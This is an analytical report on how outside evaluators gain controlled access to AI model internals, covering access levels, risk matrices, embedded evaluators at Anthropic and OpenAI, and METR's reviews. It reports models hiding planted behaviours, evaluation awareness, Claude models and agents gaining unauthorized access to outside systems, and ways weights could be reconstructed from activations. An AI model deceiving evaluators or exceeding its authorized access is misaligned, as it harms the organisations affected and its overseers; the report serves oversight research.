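# Institutional models for giving outside researchers controlled access to AI model internals

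## Model internals, levels of access and the tasks that can be divided

Controlled access to model internals lets researchers outside an AI company study how a model works on the inside without giving them a copy to keep. Most companies that build the strongest models keep them closed, so customers can send text to the company's computers and get text back but can't see the computation in between. That is enough for a lot of testing, but researchers looking for hidden defects, dormant abilities or deception often need to see that computation. The company has an obvious reason not to hand over a copy, since the model is its main product. The public also has a reason to object, because anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards and run the model unmonitored.

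Several institutions now try to let outside researchers study a model's internals without copying the model. Some bring evaluators into the developer's offices, some are government laboratories, and some run the researcher's program where the model is held and release only checked results. The developer often keeps most of the tasks involved in controlling access. These tasks could instead be divided among several approved bodies, so that one stores the model, another runs the computer, another decides who gets access, and another inspects what leaves. Whether dividing them makes access safer, fairer or only slower depends on what researchers need to work with and which tasks can be separated in practice.

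### What lies inside a model

A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through a series of stages called layers, and produces a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Suppose a toy model can only answer "yes" or "no", and the prompt arrives as the number 2. The model multiplies 2 by 0.5 to get 1, then multiplies that 1 by 3 to get a score for "yes" and by 1 to get a score for "no". A standard formula called the softmax then turns these scores into probabilities. It raises e to each score and divides by the total, which gives "yes" a probability of 88% and "no" a probability of 12%, so the user most likely sees "yes".

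The three multipliers, 0.5, 3 and 1, are the weights. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every prompt. Large models have billions of weights, and anyone who has a copy of them and the code to run them has the model. The intermediate 1 is an activation, a number the model computes along the way, which changes with the prompt. The final scores, 3 and 1, are the logits.

A gradient gives, for each weight, how fast a chosen measure of error would change if that weight moved slightly. If the right answer was "no", and the error is minus the logarithm of the probability of "no", the gradients for the three weights are about 3.5, 0.88 and −0.88. Fine-tuning is further training, which moves each weight a little against its gradient. One step of size 0.1 changes the weights to about 0.15, 2.91 and 1.09, and the probability of "yes" falls from 88% to 63%. Weights, activations, gradients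 and the architecture (the plan by which the calculation fits together) make up the model internals. Logits are a borderline case, since companies have sometimes shown customers the probabilities computed from them.

Two models can behave identically on every prompt and still respond differently to tampering. A second toy model, with weights of 1, 1.5 and 0.5, computes an activation of 2 where the first computes 1, but it produces the same scores for every possible prompt, so no amount of prompting could tell the two apart. Yet the same step of fine-tuning lowers the second model's "yes" only to 74%.

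### What outputs leave out

Much of the field's vocabulary for access comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which adapted it from software testing. With black-box access, a researcher sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, and white-box access opens all of them, including the weights, and allows fine-tuning. The paper's most useful addition for this report is "de facto white-box" access, under which a researcher can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its weights. In early 2024, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of closed models had black-box access and a little documentation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Miles Brundage and colleagues, 2026) still described black-box access as typical of most third-party evaluations.

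Different internals help researchers in different ways. Logits let them measure rare behaviour with fewer runs. If a model gives a certain one-token answer once in 10,000 tries, estimating that rate by sampling takes tens of thousands of runs, whereas the probability can be calculated from the logits after one. Gradients guide the search for inputs that make a model fail by showing which small change to an input pushes hardest towards the failure. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) note in their survey of methods in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that gradients can also expose a backdoor, a planted trigger phrase that switches on hidden behaviour. Fine-tuning tests whether a harmful ability has been removed or only suppressed. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples nearly undid a language model's safety training,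 a weakness that a tester who could only ask questions might never have suspected.

For activations, they offer a thought experiment about sycophancy, the tendency to pander to the user. An evaluator worries that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. With outputs alone, the evaluator can collect examples and look for a pattern. Access to activations also makes it possible to train a simple classifier, known as a probe, to predict the user's politics from the model's internal numbers. If no probe can do this, the model lacks the information it would need to pander. This is stronger evidence than many harmless answers, though treating it as proof seems to me an overstatement, since a more sophisticated probe might succeed where a simple one failed.

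Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, testing whether models detect that they are being evaluated. If they do, and behave better as a result, test results are misleading. The researchers took six open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download) and reused 16 pairs of prompts from a 2025 study by Hua and colleagues. One prompt in each pair announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt and averaged the differences between the paired prompts to get a direction in the space of activations. Then they scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along that direction. At the best layer of every model, this score separated real conversations from test questions with an AUROC above 0.7, meaning that it had a more than 70% chance of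 ranking a random prompt of one kind above a random prompt of the other. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

A second AI model graded the answers and found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of those from each model. The internal score and the grade were barely correlated across prompts. An AUROC of 0.7 is modest, and at some layers the score did worse than chance, so nobody should treat such a probe as a lie detector. But a tester who saw only the answers would have had very little evidence of test awareness.

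Developers have run into the same difficulty with their own models. In September 2026 Anthropic published a reassessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems. According to noze's news report *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the company's July diagnosis had relied on the model's written reasoning, while the new one also drew on repeated runs of the same situations and an analysis of activations. Anthropic conceded that it had inferred too much about the model's beliefs from the model's own statements. It is hard to judge how much the activations contributed, but an outsider with only the transcripts could not have analysed them.

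There is also good evidence that white-box access does not always find more. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with planted behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model with various tools and made ten guesses. With plain chat it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised that to 58.0%, and it was a black-box tool, in which a helper model wrote many varied openings for the target model to continue. Tools that used internals helped on some of the easier targets, where average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%, but one of them lowered success everywhere. This was partly because the agent often failed to use good evidence that a tool had given it, so a skilled person might get more out of the internals. The best tool also requires more access than an ordinary chat window allows,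 because it feeds the model raw text without the usual chat formatting.

### Levels of access

Lists of the access researchers might need go back to *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023). The paper sorts access into sampling, fine-tuning, inspecting internals, modifying internals, and a "meta" category for things like training data and earlier versions of the model. Bucknall and Trager also recorded how researchers accessed the models studied in 66 safety papers. Of the 25 papers on explaining a model's inner workings, 14 used models from the researchers' own organisation, 9 used openly available ones and 2 combined sources. None relied only on a company's public interface.

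Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) turned such lists into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They had in mind the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. The levels differ in what the evaluator can do with the model, what the company discloses about it, and how long the evaluator has. Each level includes the one before.

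| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries; versions from during training; versions without refusals; the model's written reasoning; safety filters on or off | Topics in the training data; standing instructions to the model; brief statements about internal tests; details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; token probabilities; choice of sampling method; responses of the safety filters | Settings and tool connections; methods behind the company's internal tests | At least 20 business days |
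| AL3 | All activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator defines; direct access to the safety filters | Breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

In practice, access has fallen short of even the first row. Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

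Charnock and colleagues nonetheless judge AL2 to be "clearly within reach" for the leading companies today, since companies have already offered parts of it at various times, including fine-tuning and token probabilities. They also think that the security risks are small and that familiar measures, such as controlled interfaces and confidentiality agreements, can manage the rest. The security claim is more doubtful, since they acknowledge that token probabilities can reveal a closed model's internal dimensions and that leaked findings from fine-tuning could help an attacker.

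AL2 also excludes much of what interpretability researchers want, including full activations, which are available only at AL3. Some of the confusion over access levels comes from writers defining "grey-box" differently. Charnock and colleagues count limited access to activations as grey-box in their general overview, but leave it off their list for AL2. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for an investigator who has logs and configuration files but no internals. An agreement to provide "grey-box access" therefore guarantees very little unless it lists what that access includes.

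In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model. That November, OpenAI agreed to let Goodfire, an interpretability company, work on its internal models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed out that the announcement used the term "deep access" without explaining it.

### Reading, writing and leaking

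A taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has made the most detailed attempt to match kinds of access with kinds of danger. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on 39 experts and three online workshops, with support from Google. In its Access-Risk Matrix, a "high" rating means that a kind of access is a primary means of attack and that the attack would be much harder without it. Three of the matrix's rows matter most here.

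| Risk | Querying the model | Reading internals | Writing to internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Rebuilding its capabilities from know-how | Low | Medium | Not rated |
| Manipulation of the model | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Bypassing its safety controls | High | Medium | High |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
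| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that outlasts its approval | Medium | Not rated | High |

The main risk of reading is that sensitive information leaks out, while the main risk of writing is that the model is altered, for instance by removing its safety training or adding a backdoor. Someone therefore has to inspect what a reader takes away, whereas a writer can work on a disposable copy that is isolated from the version customers use and that the host deletes afterwards. Fine-tuning is a form of writing, so the writing row also bears on the optimism about AL2, but it is not conclusive because it groups fine-tuning with unrestricted changes to the weights.

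Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative, and the evidence supports little more than that. The ratings are based on published research, reported incidents and expert opinion, and few of the incidents involved outside evaluators. Some entries look odd. For example, the matrix has no rating for read access that continues after its approval ends, although a forgotten account that can read weights is surely a theft risk. A more significant gap is that the accompanying list of safeguards assigns each measure either to the developer alone or to the developer and evaluator jointly, and none to a third body.

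In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers copies of its language model LLaMA. The full model, including its weights, soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Meta had done some vetting, but nothing technical stopped the researchers from passing on the files.

Better vetting could still have left a large risk of a leak. If each of 100 recipients independently has only a 1% chance of leaking, through malice or carelessness, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. After a single leak, nobody can recall the copies. Vetting lowers the risk from each person, but the number of people who could cause a leak depends on who has custody of the copies.

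### Six tasks and one request

The LLaMA release ran together several jobs that an access arrangement can keep apart. There are six of them:

- Custody means holding the weights, or the keys that decrypt them. The body that does so is the custodian.
- Hosting means running the computers on which the research takes place. The body that does so is the host.
- Tools means building and maintaining the software through which a researcher records activations, computes gradients or fine-tunes.
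- Vetting means checking a particular researcher or project before access begins.
- Output checking means reviewing whatever a researcher wants to take out of the controlled environment.
- Oversight means watching over the other five, hearing complaints and withdrawing access when something goes wrong.

Writers on this subject sometimes call such jobs "layers" of an access system. This report uses "task" instead and keeps "layer" for the layers of a neural network. Accreditation differs from vetting. It is formal recognition by an authorised body that an organisation or person may perform a given task. Tlaie and Farrell, for example, want national authorities to accredit evaluators.

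Separation of duties means that no single person or body should control enough of a process to abuse it alone. Companies apply it by barring the employee who approves a payment from also sending it. Charnock and colleagues list it among the safeguards that AI companies could borrow from other industries, though they mean controls around an evaluation that the company itself runs. Dividing the six tasks among separate institutions extends the principle beyond a single company.

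Dividing tasks between bodies makes the weights safer only if a thief has to get past more than one of them. Suppose two bodies each have a 1% chance of failing, independently of each other. If the weights escape only when both fail, the chance of escape is 0.01%. If either failure is enough, the chance is about 2%, higher than with one body. Security therefore depends on what each body could do on its own, whatever its title. A host that runs the model on ordinary computers has the weights in memory, so it is in effect a second custodian unless special hardware, such as a secure enclave, keeps it from reading them.

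A university researcher might want to repeat the experiment on test awareness with a closed model and ask to record its activations on 10,000 prompts. The vetting body would first confirm the researcher's identity, ask about ties to competitors, and consider whether the project needs activations at all. It would also review the prompts, because a request involving questions about nerve agents would need different scrutiny from one involving questions about test awareness.

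The tool builder then supplies a program that records what the project needs, such as the activations at one layer for the last token of each prompt. Casper and colleagues describe a sensible way to prepare such a program, in which the researcher develops it on a mock model with full access and then submits it to run on the real one. The custodian releases the weights, or the key to them, for this run only. The host loads the model, runs the program and deletes its working copy. The researcher has to trust the host at this point, because it is hard to tell from the outside whether the host ran the model it named or a tamer version.

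Outputs become harder to check as researchers request more data. Suppose a model has 80 layers and passes 8,000 numbers per token from each layer to the next. Recording one layer at one token in each of 10,000 prompts yields 80 million numbers, or about 160 megabytes at two bytes each. Recording every layer and every token, with 500 tokens per prompt, yields 6.4 terabytes, which is too much for a person to read through. A model of that shape might have 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes, so the larger file would have room to hide about 45 copies of the whole model.

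Whatever its size, a file can also reveal the model's weights. In the toy model, anyone who sees the activation 1 and the "yes" score 3 can divide the score by the activation to recover the weight. The same method works on a large model. If a file holds both the inputs and outputs of a block of weights, 8,000 suitably varied prompts supply enough equations to solve for the whole block, and this researcher has 10,000. Casper and colleagues warn that some products of weights and activations may allow such reconstruction, even though the weights never leave the developer's servers. The checker therefore has to know which numbers are in the file, how they relate, and what was taken out in earlier requests.

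A narrower request avoids most of this. Bucknall and Trager observe that a researcher can train a probe on activations without ever seeing them. The host could compute the probe's score for each prompt and give the researcher 10,000 numbers instead of 80 million. This is less flexible, because a researcher who cannot look at the raw activations will have trouble noticing anything the probe was not built to find.

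Oversight covers the whole sequence of tasks. The overseer keeps the logs, makes sure the researcher's account closes on time, and settles disputes. Casper and colleagues propose a procedure by which a developer can object to a particular request and have someone adjudicate. The researcher needs the same right to object to the developer's decisions. If the developer also checks the outputs, it can hold back an embarrassing result and call it a security measure, which outsiders would find difficult to distinguish from a real one.

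## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The least disruptive way for a developer to give outsiders access to a model is to have them work inside the company. These embedded evaluators have access like employees', while the company keeps the weights, the computers and most of the control. The public benefit depends on what the company may hide from the evaluators and what it may stop them from publishing.

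Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) contains the most detailed terms so far. In it, the company announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems. Anthropic wrote that it wants to answer publicly for its decisions but can't publish everything that bears on them, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators' job is to see the evidence and publish conclusions about it.

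### Inside the building

Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. This informal sharing may matter as much as system access, because outsiders can't ask to see a dataset they don't know exists.

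Evaluators still have no access to customer data, legally privileged material (such as exchanges with lawyers) or model architecture. Excluding architecture matters most for the study of model internals. Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work with other companies. According to Clubic, it generally intends to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

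Architecture is hard to hide from anyone who works with activations. The shape of a file of activations from every layer would show how many layers the model has and how many numbers it passes between them. Anthropic did not name activations among its exclusions. But either the six can record them freely, and so learn a good part of the architecture, or the exclusion of architecture also keeps raw activations from them and leaves them only finished results, such as a probe's scores. Employee-like access could therefore fall well short of white-box access.

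Much of an embedded evaluator's work doesn't require access to model internals. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes people who can observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. A researcher with a full copy of the weights but no access to the staff could do very little of this.

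Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions, but only within narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the withheld information. In return, the six have accepted binding agreements, and they do not share their work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

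These are the best terms on offer. Anthropic is developing three tiers, and Reuters reported how they differ.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can dispute redactions publicly | None named |
| 3 | Employee-like | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

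SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Afterwards, Anthropic will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish. Starting a newcomer on a small job makes some sense, since an inexperienced evaluator can misread a result or accidentally publish something dangerous. But an evaluator in the lowest tier needs Anthropic's approval both to publish its criticism and to move up, which gives it a reason to keep the criticism mild.

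Anthropic compares its scheme to banking, where regulators station examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer. The company concedes that the parallel is imperfect. Most importantly, bank examiners work for a regulator, and the bank doesn't choose them and can't end the arrangement. Anthropic chose METR and wrote the tiers.

### The reviews that came before

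METR spent a year on narrower work with Anthropic before the company gave METR's staff desks. In October 2025, METR published a review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model might deliberately undermine the people and organisations using it. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and an internal review of it, answered questions in writing and let METR interview staff. METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not have been robust against a developer who tried to game the review.

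In March 2026, METR reviewed the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6, including its redactions, again with access to the unredacted text. This gives the public a modest but useful check, since readers of the public version can at least learn whether someone outside the company has seen the redacted text.

METR's May 2026 review was more critical. It found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating AI research. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also given METR some nonpublic evidence for the review. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR did not judge whether Anthropic had been right to leave that evidence out of the public report. Five months after METR published its criticism,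 Anthropic gave it more access. This is only one case, but it is evidence against the suspicion that companies invite back only the evaluators who flatter them.

METR also tried assessing several companies at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, it assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning that a model writes before it answers. METR wrote a private report for each company and released a public version. According to METR, the companies could approve which nonpublic evidence appeared in the public version but had no editorial control over it. METR also said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

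That statement is valuable because it tells readers whether they are missing anything that matters. A less visible weakness of the exercise was that participants could withdraw silently. A company that expected a bad result could have left before publication, and readers would have seen a report on only the companies that stayed. Anthropic's October announcement makes silent withdrawal harder, at least for Anthropic, because people would notice if six publicly announced evaluators disappeared.

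Some visits were longer. METR's *Updates* page says that one METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring systems in March 2026, and that one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, did a similar test at OpenAI in October. Three weeks is about 15 business days, so even these visits were shorter than the 20 that Charnock and colleagues set for their lowest level of access.

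### Bargaining over what evaluators may publish

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But according to a Reuters investigation that appeared in The Indian Express, two people familiar with the talks said that as late as October 5 both companies were privately seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish.

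The companies worried that embedded staff could carry trade secrets to a rival. One idea under discussion was to have company employees observe the evaluators, and another was to bar evaluators from being embedded at one company while working at another. Either would reduce the chance of a leak, but an observer would make it very awkward for an employee to confide in an evaluator. A ban on working at two companies at once would make evaluators harder to find, since few people have the skills for this work, and would limit their chances to compare companies, which teaches them a lot.

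Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it said, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

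Neither reply really contradicts the story. Anthropic denied only that the description fitted all of its discussions, and OpenAI addressed only approval of full texts. One of Reuters' sources also said Anthropic's position had shifted by October 8, a week before it published its terms. Most likely, the companies began with the confidentiality clauses they would use for any contractor, and Anthropic then made concessions.

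Ordinary confidentiality clauses can suppress a finding. Reuters saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Most technology companies have similar contracts with their suppliers, where the stakes are usually low. In AI evaluation, however, the same fact is often both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, how fast a company's models are improving is valuable to its competitors and is also among the things the public most needs to know. A company can therefore withhold such evidence by refusing consent to publish it, without claiming a right to edit the evaluator's work.

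Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up in return for privileged access, whether or not anyone says so. The day before Anthropic published its terms, METR proposed minimum conditions, including private interviews with staff, timely publication and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access. More than 200 researchers had already signed an open letter with similar demands. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* quotes a later METR statement promising that its report from inside Anthropic will describe the scope and limits of its work.

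In September 2026, Anthropic chose Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first announced partner for embedded evaluation. Faculty's role is to test Anthropic's models and their safeguards and to assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged at the time that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and the details of Faculty's access were still unsettled in October.

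Accenture, Faculty's owner, also makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. Anthropic presents this as an advantage because it gives Faculty practical knowledge of how organisations use models. But it also gives Accenture an interest in the public's confidence in those models. Anthropic's own conditions for a good evaluator include financial independence from the company, yet it is paying for Faculty's work, which even Anthropic considers second best, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

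### OpenAI's visitors and dismissals

OpenAI has made more general commitments. In September 2026 it said that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing starts and should disclose methods and conflicts of interest. It also said that assessors should control their findings and developers should protect sensitive information. When Anthropic published its terms in October, OpenAI had not yet presented its own plan for embedded evaluators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

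METR and Redwood Research's investigation of a hack gives better evidence of how OpenAI treats visitors in practice. Earlier in 2026, autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models set off the hack, which compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, because the records they received had gaps. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out what was missing.

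OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from METR and Redwood's report. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They stood by their findings, said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and praised the access they eventually got. But they also disclosed that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

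They deserve credit for admitting this, and it points to a limit on any publication right. An evaluator who may publish everything can still soften a sentence to protect their future access. Anthropic's October terms don't remove that pressure, since the company can decline to renew the arrangement. It would weaken only if developers had to admit even evaluators they disliked.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Korbak said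 that the company's complaint was about the manner of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both accounts could be partly true, since someone whose job is to brief an evaluator can still share more than the rules allow. Either way, other employees now have a reason to hesitate before answering an evaluator's questions. Private interviews would not fully solve this, because an employee could still be accused of disclosing too much. A written rule on what staff may tell evaluators would help more. Anthropic's instruction to treat the METR team like colleagues is a partial version of such a rule.

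### What the November redactions left

METR's assessment of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, is the clearest example of outsiders seeing a great deal and publishing much less. It does not directly test the October terms. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the work began well before the embedded scheme and is separate from it. The assessment's rules also gave Anthropic more freedom than the October terms. Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted information.

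METR staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. According to METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, Anthropic shared measurements from several stages of training, the computing power devoted to each, test scores of internal models, forecasts for future ones, and interviews with the responsible staff. The summary doesn't list weights or activations, which METR needed less than the company's records for this assessment.

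METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

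The report also included information that only an insider could have provided. It disclosed the codenames of three unreleased models and the months they finished training, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It also described informal staff polls in which users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR warned that these polls were very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into their answers and individual speedups do not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

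The blogger thezvi pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone would still leave room to argue for a single jump followed by progress at the old pace, and that the unreleased models rule this out. Anthropic had previously published an estimate of 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The correction was small, since 1.7 lies well within METR's confidence interval. The larger gain was that someone outside the company had looked at the data and agreed that the acceleration was real.

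Most of the evidence behind these conclusions was not made public. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted much of what it considered most informative, and it included a table showing which key evidence it could and could not discuss. The redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. METR had seen no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it added that it was not confident in this result and that its understanding had changed several times as more detailed information arrived. Readers can't tell what caused those changes or how easily METR's view might change again.

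An evaluator's word is worth less when competent people could read the evidence differently, as they could here. METR reported that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it together. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* noted that members of the METR team disagreed among themselves. METR concluded that the public had to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal for a question this important.

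McCandlish defended the redactions but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. He wrote that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would also show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. This is a serious argument, and it applies to safety research in general, since a good explanation of why something is dangerous often helps people do it. But it also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, and outsiders cannot tell which redactions it justifies. It is a reason to keep the details from the public, but not to keep the unredacted report from a second independent evaluator or a government institute, either of which could have said whether it agreed with METR.

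Under the October terms, Anthropic would probably still have redacted a good deal of the missing evidence, because its post lists compute and training information among the things it can't share publicly. Tom's Hardware gives customer data, legally privileged material and architecture as examples of what the company may redact, and a list limited to those would have left most of the training measurements publishable. The main difference is that METR could now object publicly to a particular redaction. That would embarrass Anthropic if it overreached, but it would not make the redacted evidence public.

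### How METR guards what it learns

Anyone trying to steal a developer's secrets may also target the outside evaluators who learn them. In February 2026, METR described how it tries to protect what companies tell it, sorting information into six confidentiality levels that range from public to internally siloed. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved may know about a nonpublic model, and only they can generate or see its outputs. They refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which company made it.

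New METR staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR's policy also warns them about less obvious leaks, such as the title of a meeting on a room display or a bet on a public prediction market. Even truthful denials can leak information, because if METR denied having access whenever it had none, its silence about a model would reveal that it did have access.

METR's device rules are stricter than those of most small nonprofits. Staff must log in with FIDO2, a standard that resists phishing by tying a login to a physical device. Most services accept only approved computers, which run only applications from an approved list. METR collects logs from most of its platforms, checks them for unusual behaviour, and tests its security at least once a year.

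Two incidents in 2026 showed where such rules can fail. METR disclosed in August that a researcher had been running AI agents on a personal cloud server, outside the organisation's own systems. In March, a flaw in the server's largely AI-written app silently switched off the login, leaving it open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and got one of the agents to hand over its API key (the credential that lets a program use a company's models). Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits.

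METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use models heavily and produce odd errors, so the extra traffic did not stand out. The developer had also donated the credits, so there was no bill to alert METR, which at the time had no way to set a spending limit on the key. The sum gives some idea of how much in-kind support evaluators get, even though METR is funded by donations and accepts no money from AI companies.

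In May, attackers who seemed to want money, and possibly access to frontier models, began probing METR's public systems. They used AI agents to look for weaknesses and also tried stolen passwords and phishing. In the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query unpublished evaluation data through its public website. The database should have held only data from non-sensitive models, but it also held some outputs from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a reward. The attackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no indication that they discovered the bug.

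METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, and it calls both near misses. In March, its internal barriers worked because the researcher responsible had no sensitive credentials and the stolen key gave access only to public models. In May, they failed because someone had put data in the wrong place. METR has since separated its public applications from its internal systems, hired a security lead and started monitoring its keys for unusual use.

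Even a complete breach of METR would probably have been less serious than the LLaMA leak, because the company data METR describes holding includes no weights. It does include model outputs, credentials and confidential information about training and architecture. A developer can cancel a stolen credential but cannot undo the disclosure of its training methods. Embedding reduces the risk further, because evaluators who work on Anthropic's hardware can leave the evidence on Anthropic's systems. But the company under evaluation then runs the computers its evaluators use, and could in principle see what they are investigating.

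Anthropic keeps custody of its models, hosts them, chooses which evaluators to admit, and checks outputs, which it has the right to redact. METR screens its own staff and brings some of its own tools. No outside body oversees the arrangement. METR can complain in public, but only Anthropic can settle a dispute over access. OpenAI has divided the tasks in much the same way with its outside evaluators.

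## Government institutes that test unreleased models

The main government institutes that test unreleased models are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the federal government's technical standards agency. While embedded evaluators depend on their contract with the developer, government evaluators also have public funding, can draw on secret intelligence, and work for states that could one day require the access they now request. So far, both institutes have tested closed models only with the developers' permission.

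### Access by consent

AISI relies on voluntary agreements with the major developers (The Indian Express, *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, 2026). According to its index of its work, AISI reported on collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2025, a research memorandum with Google DeepMind that December, and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, drew on assessments of 30 models over two years.

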